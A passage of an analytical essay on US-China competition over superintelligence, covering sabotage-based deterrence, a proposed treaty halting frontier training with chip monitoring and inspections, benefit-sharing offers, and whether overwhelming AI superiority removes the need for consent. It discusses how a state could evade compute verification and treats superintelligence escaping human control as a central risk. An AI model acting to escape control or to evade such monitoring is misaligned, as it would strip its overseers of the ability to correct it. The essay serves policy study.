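If the first attack delays the rival by one year and each later attack delays it by 10% less than the one before, the total delay cannot exceed ten years, however much the leader spends. The leader would have to attack more and more often as the tenth year approached. Suppression could then succeed only if the rival gave up first or the leader improved its methods as fast as the rival improved its defences.

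*Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone and could become dangerously unstable.

### Whether the threat would deter anyone

In the RAND critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that the threat might fail even if everyone believed it. A state that stops loses its program, and a state that continues and is attacked loses much the same thing, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid an attack.

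How much this matters depends on the chance that sabotage works. Let *G* be what success would be worth to the state, *K* what the attempt costs, and *p* the chance that sabotage stops it. The threat of sabotage deters the state only if

*p* > 1 − *K* / *G*

If success is worth $10 trillion to a rival and the attempt costs $1 trillion, sabotage must work more than 90% of the time to deter it. If sabotage works only half the time, the side threatening it must also threaten at least $4 trillion of further damage, almost all of it from attacks on things other than the AI project. Abecassis makes the same point without the numbers. He distinguishes denial, which makes the forbidden act likely to fail, from punishment, which makes it painful even if it succeeds. He expects MAIM to drift from denial towards punishment, which is more likely to escalate.

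Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that a state expecting a robust response would pursue superintelligence regardless of the consequences. They also think that threats tied to especially risky methods, such as an intelligence recursion, could push a state towards safer methods even if it kept pursuing superintelligence. Their second answer seems better, because a state loses much less by changing its methods than by giving up, so a smaller threat is enough.

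*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to explain why nuclear deterrence is more stable. In a nuclear standoff, a state gains from striking first only if a successful strike is worth more than

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

where *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* is the fixed cost of acting. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, a strike with an even chance of success must be worth 102, and one with a 10% chance must be worth 910. So each side can wait safely as long as its own weapons would survive. In the race to superintelligence, the paper assumes that the loser ends up with nothing and cannot retaliate, so waiting is not safe.

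If Fearon is right about nuclear forces, a state that falls behind in AI could still retaliate. It would then be in less danger than Hendrycks and colleagues suppose, and would have less reason to race or to sabotage rival projects.

### Delaney's three conditions

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney reduces the argument to three conditions, with the United States as the leader and China as the state that might attack. He gives each condition a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

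The proposal depends on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence (70%). Many influential people in China doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence, and its leaders may find predictions of total dominance hard to take seriously. Hendrycks and Khoja had already argued that Chinese analysts should be as alert to the stakes as American ones, and that spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it are part of their job anyway.

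China must then act strongly enough to delay American AI by at least six months (60% likely). It might hold back because it fears escalation or trusts its ability to catch up by copying. Missile strikes on civilian data centres would also break with all current practice. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such norms change, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

Finally, the United States has to back down rather than risk a world war (60%). Delaney thinks most Americans care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. But Washington might think China was bluffing, since many of its past "final warnings" led to little action, or might see any concession as weakness. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on gradual escalation to show that a threat is serious.

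Multiplying Delaney's three estimates gives a chance of about 25% that sabotage, or the threat of it, substantially slows American AI. His numbers also imply a chance of about 17% that China attacks and the United States does not back down, leaving a confrontation that keeps escalating. These are one researcher's guesses, but anyone who finds MAIM attractive because it might force a settlement should also estimate the chance of escalation.

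The same reasoning applies if the United States is the attacker. Permanent suppression would require the target to back down every time. If the target has a 60% chance of backing down in each confrontation, and the confrontations are independent, the chance that it backs down every time is 36% over two confrontations and 8% over five.

### Retaliation and war

The leader in AI has the most to lose from an exchange of attacks on data centres. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, around 2% of the country's output. If retaliation destroyed a tenth of those clusters, the loss would be about $67 billion, more than the Pentagon had spent on the Iran war by mid-November.

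Sabotage could also lead to a nuclear war, which would do far more damage. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on a data centre would be a graver provocation. RAND's Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had compromised its systems, so both sides could go to war expecting to win.

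Nobody can measure this risk, but even a small one would account for most of the expected cost. Suppose the leader attacks a nuclear-armed rival twice a year and each attack has a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war. The chance of war within ten years is 18%. If the war cost the United States only one year's output, about $33 trillion, the expected loss would be roughly $670 billion a year, as much as the companies are spending on computing clusters. At a 5% discount rate, the present value of that loss is about $13 trillion, some eight times the cost of the attacks. The true chance may be much lower. According to a RAND newsletter, an article by four RAND researchers examined six ways AI could lead to a major war and concluded that it probably won't. But the article considered AI's effects in general, not a policy of attacking a nuclear power twice a year.

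### Resilience instead of sabotage

Recent work at RAND recommends making AI projects harder to attack, which is close to the opposite of what MAIM requires. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would also disperse and defend its data centres, gather better intelligence, keep up in AI research and prepare its society for attacks that use AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends that the United States be able to withstand whatever happens, without trying to win the race or slow it.

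*AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds that the United States still lacks a clear policy for deterring attacks on its AI industry. It recommends a detailed, mostly secret plan and a short, deliberately less specific public statement. Threatening sanctions or worse against anyone who sabotages an American project would make it harder for China to deter American projects by threatening sabotage, as MAIM requires.

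Mazarr's case depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, in some fields years before others, so that nobody can gain total dominance at a single moment. If he is right, states have little reason to start a war over it. If an intelligence recursion instead happened within months, a promise not to attack would be hardest to rely on when it mattered most. But Patell and Guest point out that a rival may need to believe such a promise only until the strategic situation changes.

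Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive race between heavily defended projects would invite panic. Their approach at least tries to stop anyone from building a superintelligence that nobody can control, whereas resilience leaves both countries free to build one. For a leader considering permanent suppression, though, the RAND proposals mainly show how costs could rise. Its rivals could also use dispersal, stronger defences and spare capacity, each of which would make the next attack more expensive or less effective.

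## The proposal for a US-Chinese agreement to halt superintelligence development

A leader could try to stop its rivals' projects by agreement instead of sabotage. The most detailed proposal for this comes from four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including David Abecassis, the critic of MAIM. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), contains fifteen articles of treaty text with a commentary on each. Under the treaty, the United States and China would stop developing more capable general-purpose AI and lead a coalition that keeps everyone else from developing it, possibly for decades.

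The agreement could not preserve an American monopoly, because American companies would have to stop too. The four researchers accept this because they expect superintelligence built with today's methods to escape human control and cause human extinction. They think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. They admit that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to one.

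### Limits on training, chips and research

The limits on training count the total number of arithmetic operations that a training run takes.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Forbidden |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and only listed methods are allowed |
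| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Owning a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Only at a monitored site |

By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the main limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using these models under the halt, so AI would stay at roughly its present level.

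The rule on chips follows from the limits on training. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so *n* of them need about 10⁹/*n* seconds for a training run of 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about two years. A hobbyist is therefore unlikely to break the ban by accident, and someone trying to cheat would need far more hardware than anyone may keep outside a monitored site.

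Each government would have 120 days to find and start monitoring every large group of chips, although an appendix to the draft allows up to two years for groups of 16 to 100 H100s. Owners would keep their chips, but some would have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. The coalition could also cap production, so that no member could stockpile chips, leave the agreement and race ahead in AI development.

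The compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, so the agreement's compute limits would soon fail if research continued. Governments would therefore ban work on much more efficient training, on training spread across unmonitored sites and on better AI chips. They would also ban teaching, publishing or funding this work. Researchers could still build AI for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery.

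An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions after researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems (making AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend). They would also want a jointly monitored project to take over the development of superintelligence.

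They don't expect governments to adopt all this at once. In the path they sketch, which has no dates, Washington and Beijing would first renounce AI cyberattacks on each other's power grids, hospitals and elections. The two governments would then set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential information about their most powerful systems, and warn each other of large training runs. Next, they would test inspection methods while negotiating the limits themselves.

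### How inspectors would check

Inspectors would have to confirm that a data centre is doing the work its owner declared, and that no other chips are doing undeclared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent ways to do this for projects that use thousands of chips over several months.

| Method | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of what they run | Some exist, but governments could probably defeat them |
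| Network taps | A device reads the data passing between chips and compares it with the owner's declaration | Engineers still have to design and test suitable devices |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors repeat some of the declared work and check that the total matches the site's power use | Technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Usable with little preparation |
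| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Usable with little preparation |
| Intelligence | Each government spies on the other | In use already |

Suppose an operator declares that 10,000 chips were used for a month to answer customers' questions. Inspectors could pick a few hours at random, rerun the declared programs on a small cluster that both governments trust, and check whether the results match. They would then compare the total declared work with an estimate based on power meter readings. If the estimate were 20% higher, the operator would have to explain the difference.

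Scher and colleagues take their timetable from a 2024 report by Onni Aarne and colleagues, who estimate that chips able to resist tampering by a competent government would take two to five years to develop. Putting these new chips into use might take another four years, though Scher and colleagues think engineers could refit existing chips in one or two. Remote monitoring is therefore about three to nine years away.

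Until the devices are ready, inspectors would have to work inside the data centres, and owners would have to switch off any chips the inspectors could not check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise concludes that physical access can often replace technology that nobody has built yet. So the two governments could begin sooner if they were willing to admit each other's inspectors to every large data centre.

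The ban on research would be harder to police. The leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps a few hundred people matter most to frontier development. Both governments could interview them, keep track of their jobs and place auditors in their organisations. But a few people with ordinary computers, working on a different approach to AI, might well go unnoticed.

One weakness in the draft is that the executive council must approve each surprise inspection by consensus. A government would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites, which is the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish. Each government could treat the other's refusal as evidence of guilt, but it would then be relying on its own spies again.

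One of the technical assumptions is also out of date. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does, so slow cables between chips can prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. This was enough in August 2025, when running existing models did not obviously help anyone build superintelligence. AI now does a growing share of the leading developers' research, so inspectors would also need to know what the running models are used for. Scher and colleagues warned that such checks would be more difficult and expensive, and might become impossible.

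### What it would cost

The draft doesn't estimate the total cost or propose a budget for the inspectorate, which the United States and China would fund. As a rough comparison, the IAEA spends about $200 million a year on inspections and monitors over 700 nuclear facilities, or about $285,000 for each. If the coalition gathered its chips into 2,000 sites and spent ten times as much on each because inspectors were always present, the inspections would cost $5.7 billion a year, with a present value of $114 billion. American technology companies are spending almost six times that present value on computing clusters this year.

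Some owners would also want compensation, which the American constitution requires when the government takes private property. Governments might buy chips or subsidise electricity at the monitored sites. At the 2025 price of an H100, buying a tenth of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips would cost about $63 billion.

The benefits of better AI that everyone would forgo are probably worth much more than either sum. Suppose more capable AI would raise American growth by half a percentage point a year in an otherwise flat economy of $33 trillion. A 20-year halt would then cost about $19 trillion in present value, counting only output lost during those years. Losing all American output permanently would cost $660 trillion, so the halt would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of extinction by about three percentage points. If AI would add two points to growth each year, the halt would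 cost $82 trillion and would have to lower the chance by more than 12 points. These calculations value people only for what they produce, so they understate the case for a halt. The 10% risk that Scher and colleagues cite lies between the two thresholds. A government could therefore accept their estimate and still hesitate if it expected AI to raise growth enough.

Inspection would also expose secrets. For every monitored training run, a developer would have to show inspectors its code and data and give them a copy of the model if they asked. The inspectorate would pass everything it learned to both governments. These runs would be well below today's frontier, which limits what a spy could gain. The register of the locations of every large group of chips is a bigger problem for a military planner, because it would also serve as a list of targets. Scher and colleagues regard this as an advantage,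 because the fear of losing the chips would discourage cheating.

Tracking researchers and censoring their work would give governments powers that some would abuse. The four researchers concede this, but think that leaving a handful of people in sole control of a superintelligence would threaten freedom more. They may be right, but that would do little to reassure a researcher whose own government is likely to abuse these powers.

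The clearest concession to China is in the trade rules. Members could normally sell AI chips to each other as long as inspectors tracked them, so Washington would have to give up most of its present controls on chips for China. Both governments would have to approve sales of chipmaking machines, so the United States could keep blocking them. Smaller states would get access to chips and existing models, and perhaps security guarantees. The draft does not estimate the cost of any of these terms.

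### Offers to share the benefits

Other proposals would offer rivals a share in the benefits of superintelligence in return for their cooperation. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that a coalition of democracies should take a clear lead in AI, partly by denying its adversaries chips. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer the technology's benefits to countries that supported it. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would be better off if they stopped competing and accepted the same terms.

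Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed similar terms in *Situational Awareness* (2024) but was more specific about timing. He argued that the United States should make its offer to China once it is clear that America will win the race. China would accept limits on its own AI in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference. Scher and colleagues classify both plans as racing ahead while slowing opponents.

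Both authors assume a Western lead large enough to make China give up hope of winning. Such a lead makes the offer cheap. It also makes the promise harder to believe, since China would be relying on the goodwill of a country it could no longer threaten. If China thinks it has a probability *p* of winning the race, and that the winner would keep its promise with probability *k*, then, ignoring the costs of racing, the promised share of the prize must be at least

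*p* / *k*

If China puts its chance of winning at 30% and the chance that America keeps its word at 50%, it would want a promise of 60% of the prize. If its chance of winning falls to 2% and its trust in America falls to 10%, a promise of 20% is enough. But if its trust then falls below 2%, even a promise of the whole prize is not enough. With Chinese models only months behind, China has little reason yet to think that it will lose.

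Under the halt, China would receive the benefits, mainly existing chips and models, while it could still retaliate if the supply stopped. This is an advantage because neither side would have to trust a future winner, at least until the halt ended.

### Force against holdouts

Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that someone else would catch up in a couple of years if only the United States and China paused. The agreement therefore has to restrict AI development even in states that haven't signed it.

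Members would refuse to sell non-members AI chips or the machines that make them. If a state still seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members would impose sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The other members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression. The draft cites Stuxnet and the 2025 strikes on Iran as precedents.

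A member could withdraw from the agreement with a year's notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, and the other members could still attack it if it resumed dangerous work. These terms are much tougher than those that let North Korea withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also leave smaller states no safe way to refuse, so while the United States and China would be consenting to the agreement, some other states would go along with it out of fear.

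China's consent would still make enforcement much easier. China would want other states to comply, as the Soviet Union did with nuclear non-proliferation, and a state that refused to join would struggle to find anyone to sell it chips.

Suppose ten other states could attempt a superintelligence project, and each one outside the agreement has a 5% chance a year of requiring a $40 billion military campaign. If all ten stay out, the expected cost is $20 billion a year, with a present value of $400 billion. If eight join and comply, the present value falls to $80 billion. Their consent is therefore worth $320 billion to the enforcers, but the remaining cost is still large. It would be far larger if one of the holdouts were Russia, since attacking its data centres would carry the same risk of nuclear war as attacking China's. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that major military powers will join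 only if it suits them.

### Whether cheating would pay

A government that secretly built the only superintelligence might gain so much that no ordinary penalty could deter it. Let success be worth *G*, let getting caught cost *K*, and let *d* be the chance that inspectors find the project in time. A government that thinks only of these stakes will comply if

*d* > *G* / (*G* + *K*)

Inspectors must catch at least 91% of attempts if success is worth ten times the penalty, and 99% if it is worth a hundred times the penalty.

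Several imperfect methods combined could reach the lower figure. Four independent checks, each with an even chance of exposing a project, would together find it 94% of the time. They would do worse if one precaution, such as putting the whole project inside a military base, defeated several checks at once. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, then ran a secret program that employed tens of thousands of people and lasted into the 1990s. This shows how far a determined government will go, but it is weaker evidence about treaties with inspections, because that treaty had none.

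Hidden projects would also be slow. A site with 1,000 H100s, which satellites could easily miss, would need more than three years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the agreement's limit. If inspectors had a 7% chance of finding the site each month, they would have a 94% chance of finding it before the run finished. But if secret research first cut the compute required threefold a year for three years, the run would take about six weeks, and inspectors would have only a 10% chance of finding the site in that time. The agreement therefore depends heavily on the research ban, the part inspectors are least able to check.

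A government that openly breaks the agreement may be a bigger danger, because it would still have its data centres after expelling the inspectors. The largest data centre in the world could do a training run a thousand times the limit in about ten days, though the government would also need to know how to use the run to build a superintelligence, which nobody would have been allowed to study. By comparison, the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed for a year's warning. Scher and colleagues say that destroying the chips and the factories that make them could give a decade or more, but they keep both because existing AI is so useful. They also mention switches that would let each government permanently disable the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft. Without such switches, the time available to respond looks dangerously short.

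It is also unclear what penalty the United States or China would face for breaking the agreement. The council could not find China in breach without China's consent. The United States could still attack on its own evidence, with all the dangers of MAIM, or abandon the agreement and resume the race. The threat of a resumed race would hardly deter a government that expected to win it.

The best reply to the objection is that superintelligence may not be worth having. Suppose a government thinks its own secret superintelligence would escape control with probability *x*, and that losing control would be ten times as bad as success would be good. Cheating is then a losing bet if *x* is above about 9%, even if nobody could ever detect it. Such a government would have no reason to cheat if it shared the draft's 10% estimate.

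But the governments that think superintelligence is least dangerous are the most likely to cheat. Everyone's estimate of the danger should also fall as alignment research succeeds, so the temptation to cheat would be greatest just before the halt was due to end. The objection is therefore decisive against a deal between governments that mainly see superintelligence as a prize. It is much weaker if both governments fear superintelligence and expect to keep fearing it, and a deal would probably have to wait until they do.

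### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have taken only small steps toward such an agreement. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. President Trump and Xi went somewhat further at a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, establishing a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreeing to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical statements. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue was to meet by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

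Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work in practice, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reported that the two leaders also agreed to set minimum safeguards for AI, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence. The report gives little detail about the safeguards, and it is weak evidence for a commitment that Bessent did not describe.

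The military pledge resembles the opening declarations in the draft's sequence, and the incident channel belongs to the next step. Neither government has accepted limits on training, a count of its chips or inspections. They also disagree about whether to go further. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Xi gives up less by taking his position, since China is behind and would benefit from a slower race.

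Washington is still relying on suppression. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it announced its rule against renting chips to Chinese companies. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the dispute over chips remained unresolved after the meeting. Bessent said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and they have yet to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

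## Whether overwhelming AI superiority would make consent unnecessary

Washington and Beijing have a reason to bargain over AI because each can still hurt the other. A state with the only superintelligence might not face that pressure. It would then have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. This definition covers what a state could do with its lead, but not how much it would have to spend, year after year, to stop anyone else from building a superintelligence, or whether other states' consent would still save it anything.

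### Machines that watch and fight

Personnel account for much of the cost of suppression today. In one estimate, troops made up more than half the annual cost of containing Iraq. Uncrewed aircraft and ships would remove most of that expense. They would also ease political limits, since voters are slower to turn against a campaign in which none of their own soldiers die. AI could read every intercepted message and study every satellite image, which no intelligence agency has the staff to do. If automated factories replaced lost equipment cheaply, the leader could treat a forbidden project abroad as a routine police matter.

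Surveillance could become cheap too. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) imagines a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around their neck. AI analyzes the recordings in real time and refers anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone on Earth would cost less than 1% of world output. He offers the price as an example of what might become possible and takes no position on whether to build such a system.

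Watching today's population of about 8.3 billion at $140 per person would cost $1.2 trillion a year, with a present value of $23 trillion at a 5% discount rate. A leader paying for all of it would spend about 3.5% of current American output each year. If AI had made its economy ten times larger, the share would be 0.35%. A leader worried only about AI could start by watching 10 million people with the relevant skills for $1.4 billion a year, about six times the budget of the bureau that enforces the chip controls. This would be less useful once AI systems could do the research themselves, because a hidden project might then need chips and a stolen model but hardly any experts.

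### Outgrowing everyone else

A leader might also become dominant without attacking anyone. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how this could happen once AI can do all human physical and mental work. Today, getting richer does not give a country many more workers. With such AI, it could spend its output on more machine labour, which would produce more output, so growth would keep speeding up. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect a large acceleration.

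In the simplest version of the argument, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If output starts at *Y*<sub>0</sub> and *k* is a constant, output after *t* years is

*Y*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*)

Suppose the leader starts with 60% of world output and grows at 30% a year, while everyone else together has 40% and grows at 20%. After three years the leader's output has risen tenfold and the others' by a factor of 2.5, so the leader has 86% of the total. About four months later it has 98%. (The formula gives infinite output soon after that, so real growth would have to slow at some point.)

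The leader needs more than half of world output at the start, because otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks AI could raise that share above half, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a comparable change would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half, but if the United States relied on their combined output, its superiority over its rivals would depend on its allies' consent.

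Copying is a more serious obstacle. Countries that are behind can adopt technology without inventing it, and the leader's own companies would want to sell to them. Forethought expects American AI to direct workers in, for example, German factories, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. The robots those factories built would then be in Germany. Washington could forbid such sales, but its companies would lose a great deal of revenue. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading, most likely by an American-led bloc extending today's chip controls. Outgrowing the world would therefore still require a good deal of suppression.

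Forethought also considers space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that claimed most of the remaining energy while it was ahead could make a temporary lead permanent, though others might foresee this and try to stop it.

### When an early lead lasts

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), models two blocs that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Each gap can affect the others. Better AI spreads more widely, developers learn from wider use how to improve it, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Copying and slow investment counteract these effects. Sytsma gives the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months and simulates 20 years thousands of times, varying the assumed strength of each effect.

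The gap between the leader and the follower eventually closed in about 20% of runs, whether the head start was long or short. The leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's in 39% to 62% of all runs, depending on the length of the head start and how fast investment adjusted. About 96% of these runs involved AI progress that sped up further AI progress. In the rest, the main cause was slower growth from the leader reinvesting its income in hardware.

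These percentages are poor estimates of how likely dominance is. Sytsma drew the main measure of self-reinforcing progress evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and any value above zero makes a technology lead self-reinforcing. About five in eight runs therefore assumed conditions that strongly favour the leader. The model also assumes that developers can control their AI. The model is more useful for comparing responses than for predicting the outcome.

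Sytsma tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. One response was to restrict the leader's access to chips and slow its infrastructure building. The strongest version of this response prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20 in 93% of cases where AI progress was not self-reinforcing, but in only 12% of cases where it was. Acting earlier helped in the self-reinforcing cases, but strong measures still succeeded only about a quarter of the time.

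A hundredfold economic advantage would make suppression easy to afford. If the leader invested 10% of its income in hardware, it would spend as much each year as the follower produced in ten. But Sytsma stresses that economic dominance does not show that the leader can compel others by force, because that also depends on deterrence, institutions and political choices.

A large relative lead doesn't keep a rival below a fixed level of capability either. In the example of accelerating growth, the rest of the world's share of output falls from 40% to 2%, but its output almost triples. If superintelligence takes a fixed number of chips, those countries end up closer to affording them. With a large enough lead, the leader might tolerate a weaker superintelligence, and it would then need neither suppression nor consent. That would be reasonable if the leader could always defend itself, but reckless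 if a small state's superintelligence could design, say, a disease that spread before anyone had a vaccine. A leader that feared such weapons would have to keep every other state below the threshold for superintelligence, however poor those states were by comparison.

### Before the lead is decisive

Sytsma's results imply that a follower has a reason to act early, before the leader is strong enough to ignore it. As in the sabotage proposal, China and Russia might attack American data centres or chip factories before a superintelligence could disable their nuclear forces. *The Manhattan Trap* adds that they might expect a limited attack not to escalate, since Washington would also want to avoid a nuclear war.

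*The Manhattan Trap* identifies three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of such a war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be little reason to race them. Washington might hide its progress, but that is unlikely for a project that needs huge data centres and thousands of staff. Or China might hold back from war because it expected to win the race, but then the race would be so close that slowing down for safety could lose it for the United States.

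This argument assumes that governments recognise the danger and respond rationally to it, and Delaney's doubts about whether Chinese leaders take superintelligence seriously apply here too. Still, it corrects a common mistake in the case for superiority, which is to count only the risks that remain once the lead is secure. A government deciding today whether to seek an overwhelming lead also has to count the risk of war while it pulls ahead and the risk of losing control of what it builds. If the yearly chance of war is 5% during that time, and pulling ahead takes five years, the chance of war over the whole period is about 23%.

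The risk of losing control of a superintelligence may not deter a country from building one. *The Manhattan Trap* gives the example of a United States that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If the US government thinks Chinese dominance would be as bad as losing control, it goes ahead and accepts a 10% chance of human extinction.

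The paper calls the choice a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In its example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a race is worth 1. If one side races alone, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. (The printed table swaps these last two payoffs by mistake.) Each side should then hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will. But this result depends on racing alone being worth less than mutual restraint. A leader confident that it could win safely might value racing alone at 20, and it would then race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. Overwhelming superiority could produce this confidence, so the hope expressed in the paper that states will need little enforcement applies much better to frightened, evenly matched states than to a leader that thinks it has won.

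### Nuclear forces

The leader's advantage is not decisive if a rival can still destroy the leader's cities. Suppose a rival has 500 warheads and the leader can stop each one with 99% probability, either on the ground or in flight. On average, five will get through. For a 90% chance that none do, the leader must stop each warhead with about 99.98% probability. The leader could not test such a defence realistically, and the rival could respond by building more warheads or hiding them better.

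The calculation assumes that each warhead has to be stopped separately. A superintelligence might find a way to block the launch order, which would stop all of them at once. Nobody can rule this out, but the leader would be risking its cities on an attack that had never been tried. Unless it was extremely confident that the attack would work, it would still have a strong reason to avoid cornering a nuclear-armed rival. It would have much less reason to be careful with a state that had no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally.

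### Programs on other states' territory

To keep rival projects visible indefinitely, cheaper surveillance would also have to improve as fast as AI algorithms do, because better algorithms let a project do the same work with fewer chips. With today's satellites, a project that now takes a million H100s could become too small to find in about four and a half years. If the smallest site the leader can detect also halved in size every year, this would take about 13 years. A leader with much better AI might manage this, especially if it kept its own discoveries secret and its rivals had few researchers left, but it would have to keep detection improving at that pace for as long as the ban lasted.

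Someone would also have to investigate each suspicious site, usually in a foreign country. If Bostrom's worldwide system raised one false alarm a year for every thousand people, there would be about 23,000 to investigate each day. Local police could do this cheaply if their government cooperated. If it refused, the leader would have to send its own machines across the border, and perhaps govern the territory afterwards. The occupation was the most uncertain part of the cost of invading Iraq, and nobody knows how much less an occupation by robots would cost.

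Bostrom treats surveillance and relations between states as separate problems. A government that could monitor everyone within its borders could still break the rules itself. A single state that refused to monitor its people, perhaps out of respect for their privacy, could also become a haven for forbidden work. He argues that preventing this requires global governance that can make every state comply. A dominant leader could try to provide that by force, but he warns that a world authority captured by a harmful ideology might never allow itself to be replaced.

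Chinese companies have already shown how this could happen on a small scale by getting much of their compute through third countries in Southeast Asia. An overwhelmingly strong leader could threaten such countries more effectively than Washington does now. But if Forethought is right about German factories, the leader would also trade with these countries and fill them with the equipment that evaders need.

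### Why strong rulers still want willing subjects

Governments have faced a similar problem with taxes. *No Taxation without Administration* describes how early modern European princes struggled to raise revenue despite their great wealth. Tax increases often provoked revolts that were expensive to suppress and further reduced the crown's income.

The political scientist Margaret Levi has studied why rulers who can use force still try to avoid relying on it. Her *Why We Need a New Theory of Government* (2006) defines quasi-voluntary compliance as compliance motivated by a willingness to cooperate but backed by coercion. Most taxpayers, for example, pay both because they get something in return and because they expect the government to catch those who don't pay. *The Democratization of Compliance*, the closing chapter of her 1997 book on military service, concludes that governing by consent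 demands a lot of governments and citizens but is cheaper and less dangerous than governing by coercion.

Levi (2019), in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, distinguishes three cases:

- People who think a government is neither trustworthy nor legitimate obey only when it forces them to.
- People who think it is trustworthy obey if they believe it will make others obey too.
- People who also think it is legitimate obey without force and without that assurance.

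To be trustworthy in this sense, a government has to keep its promises, follow fair procedures and punish free-riders. French-speaking Canadians resisted serving in the world wars partly because Ottawa had broken its promises about bilingual education. They also thought the government had no right to conscript them unless someone invaded Canada.

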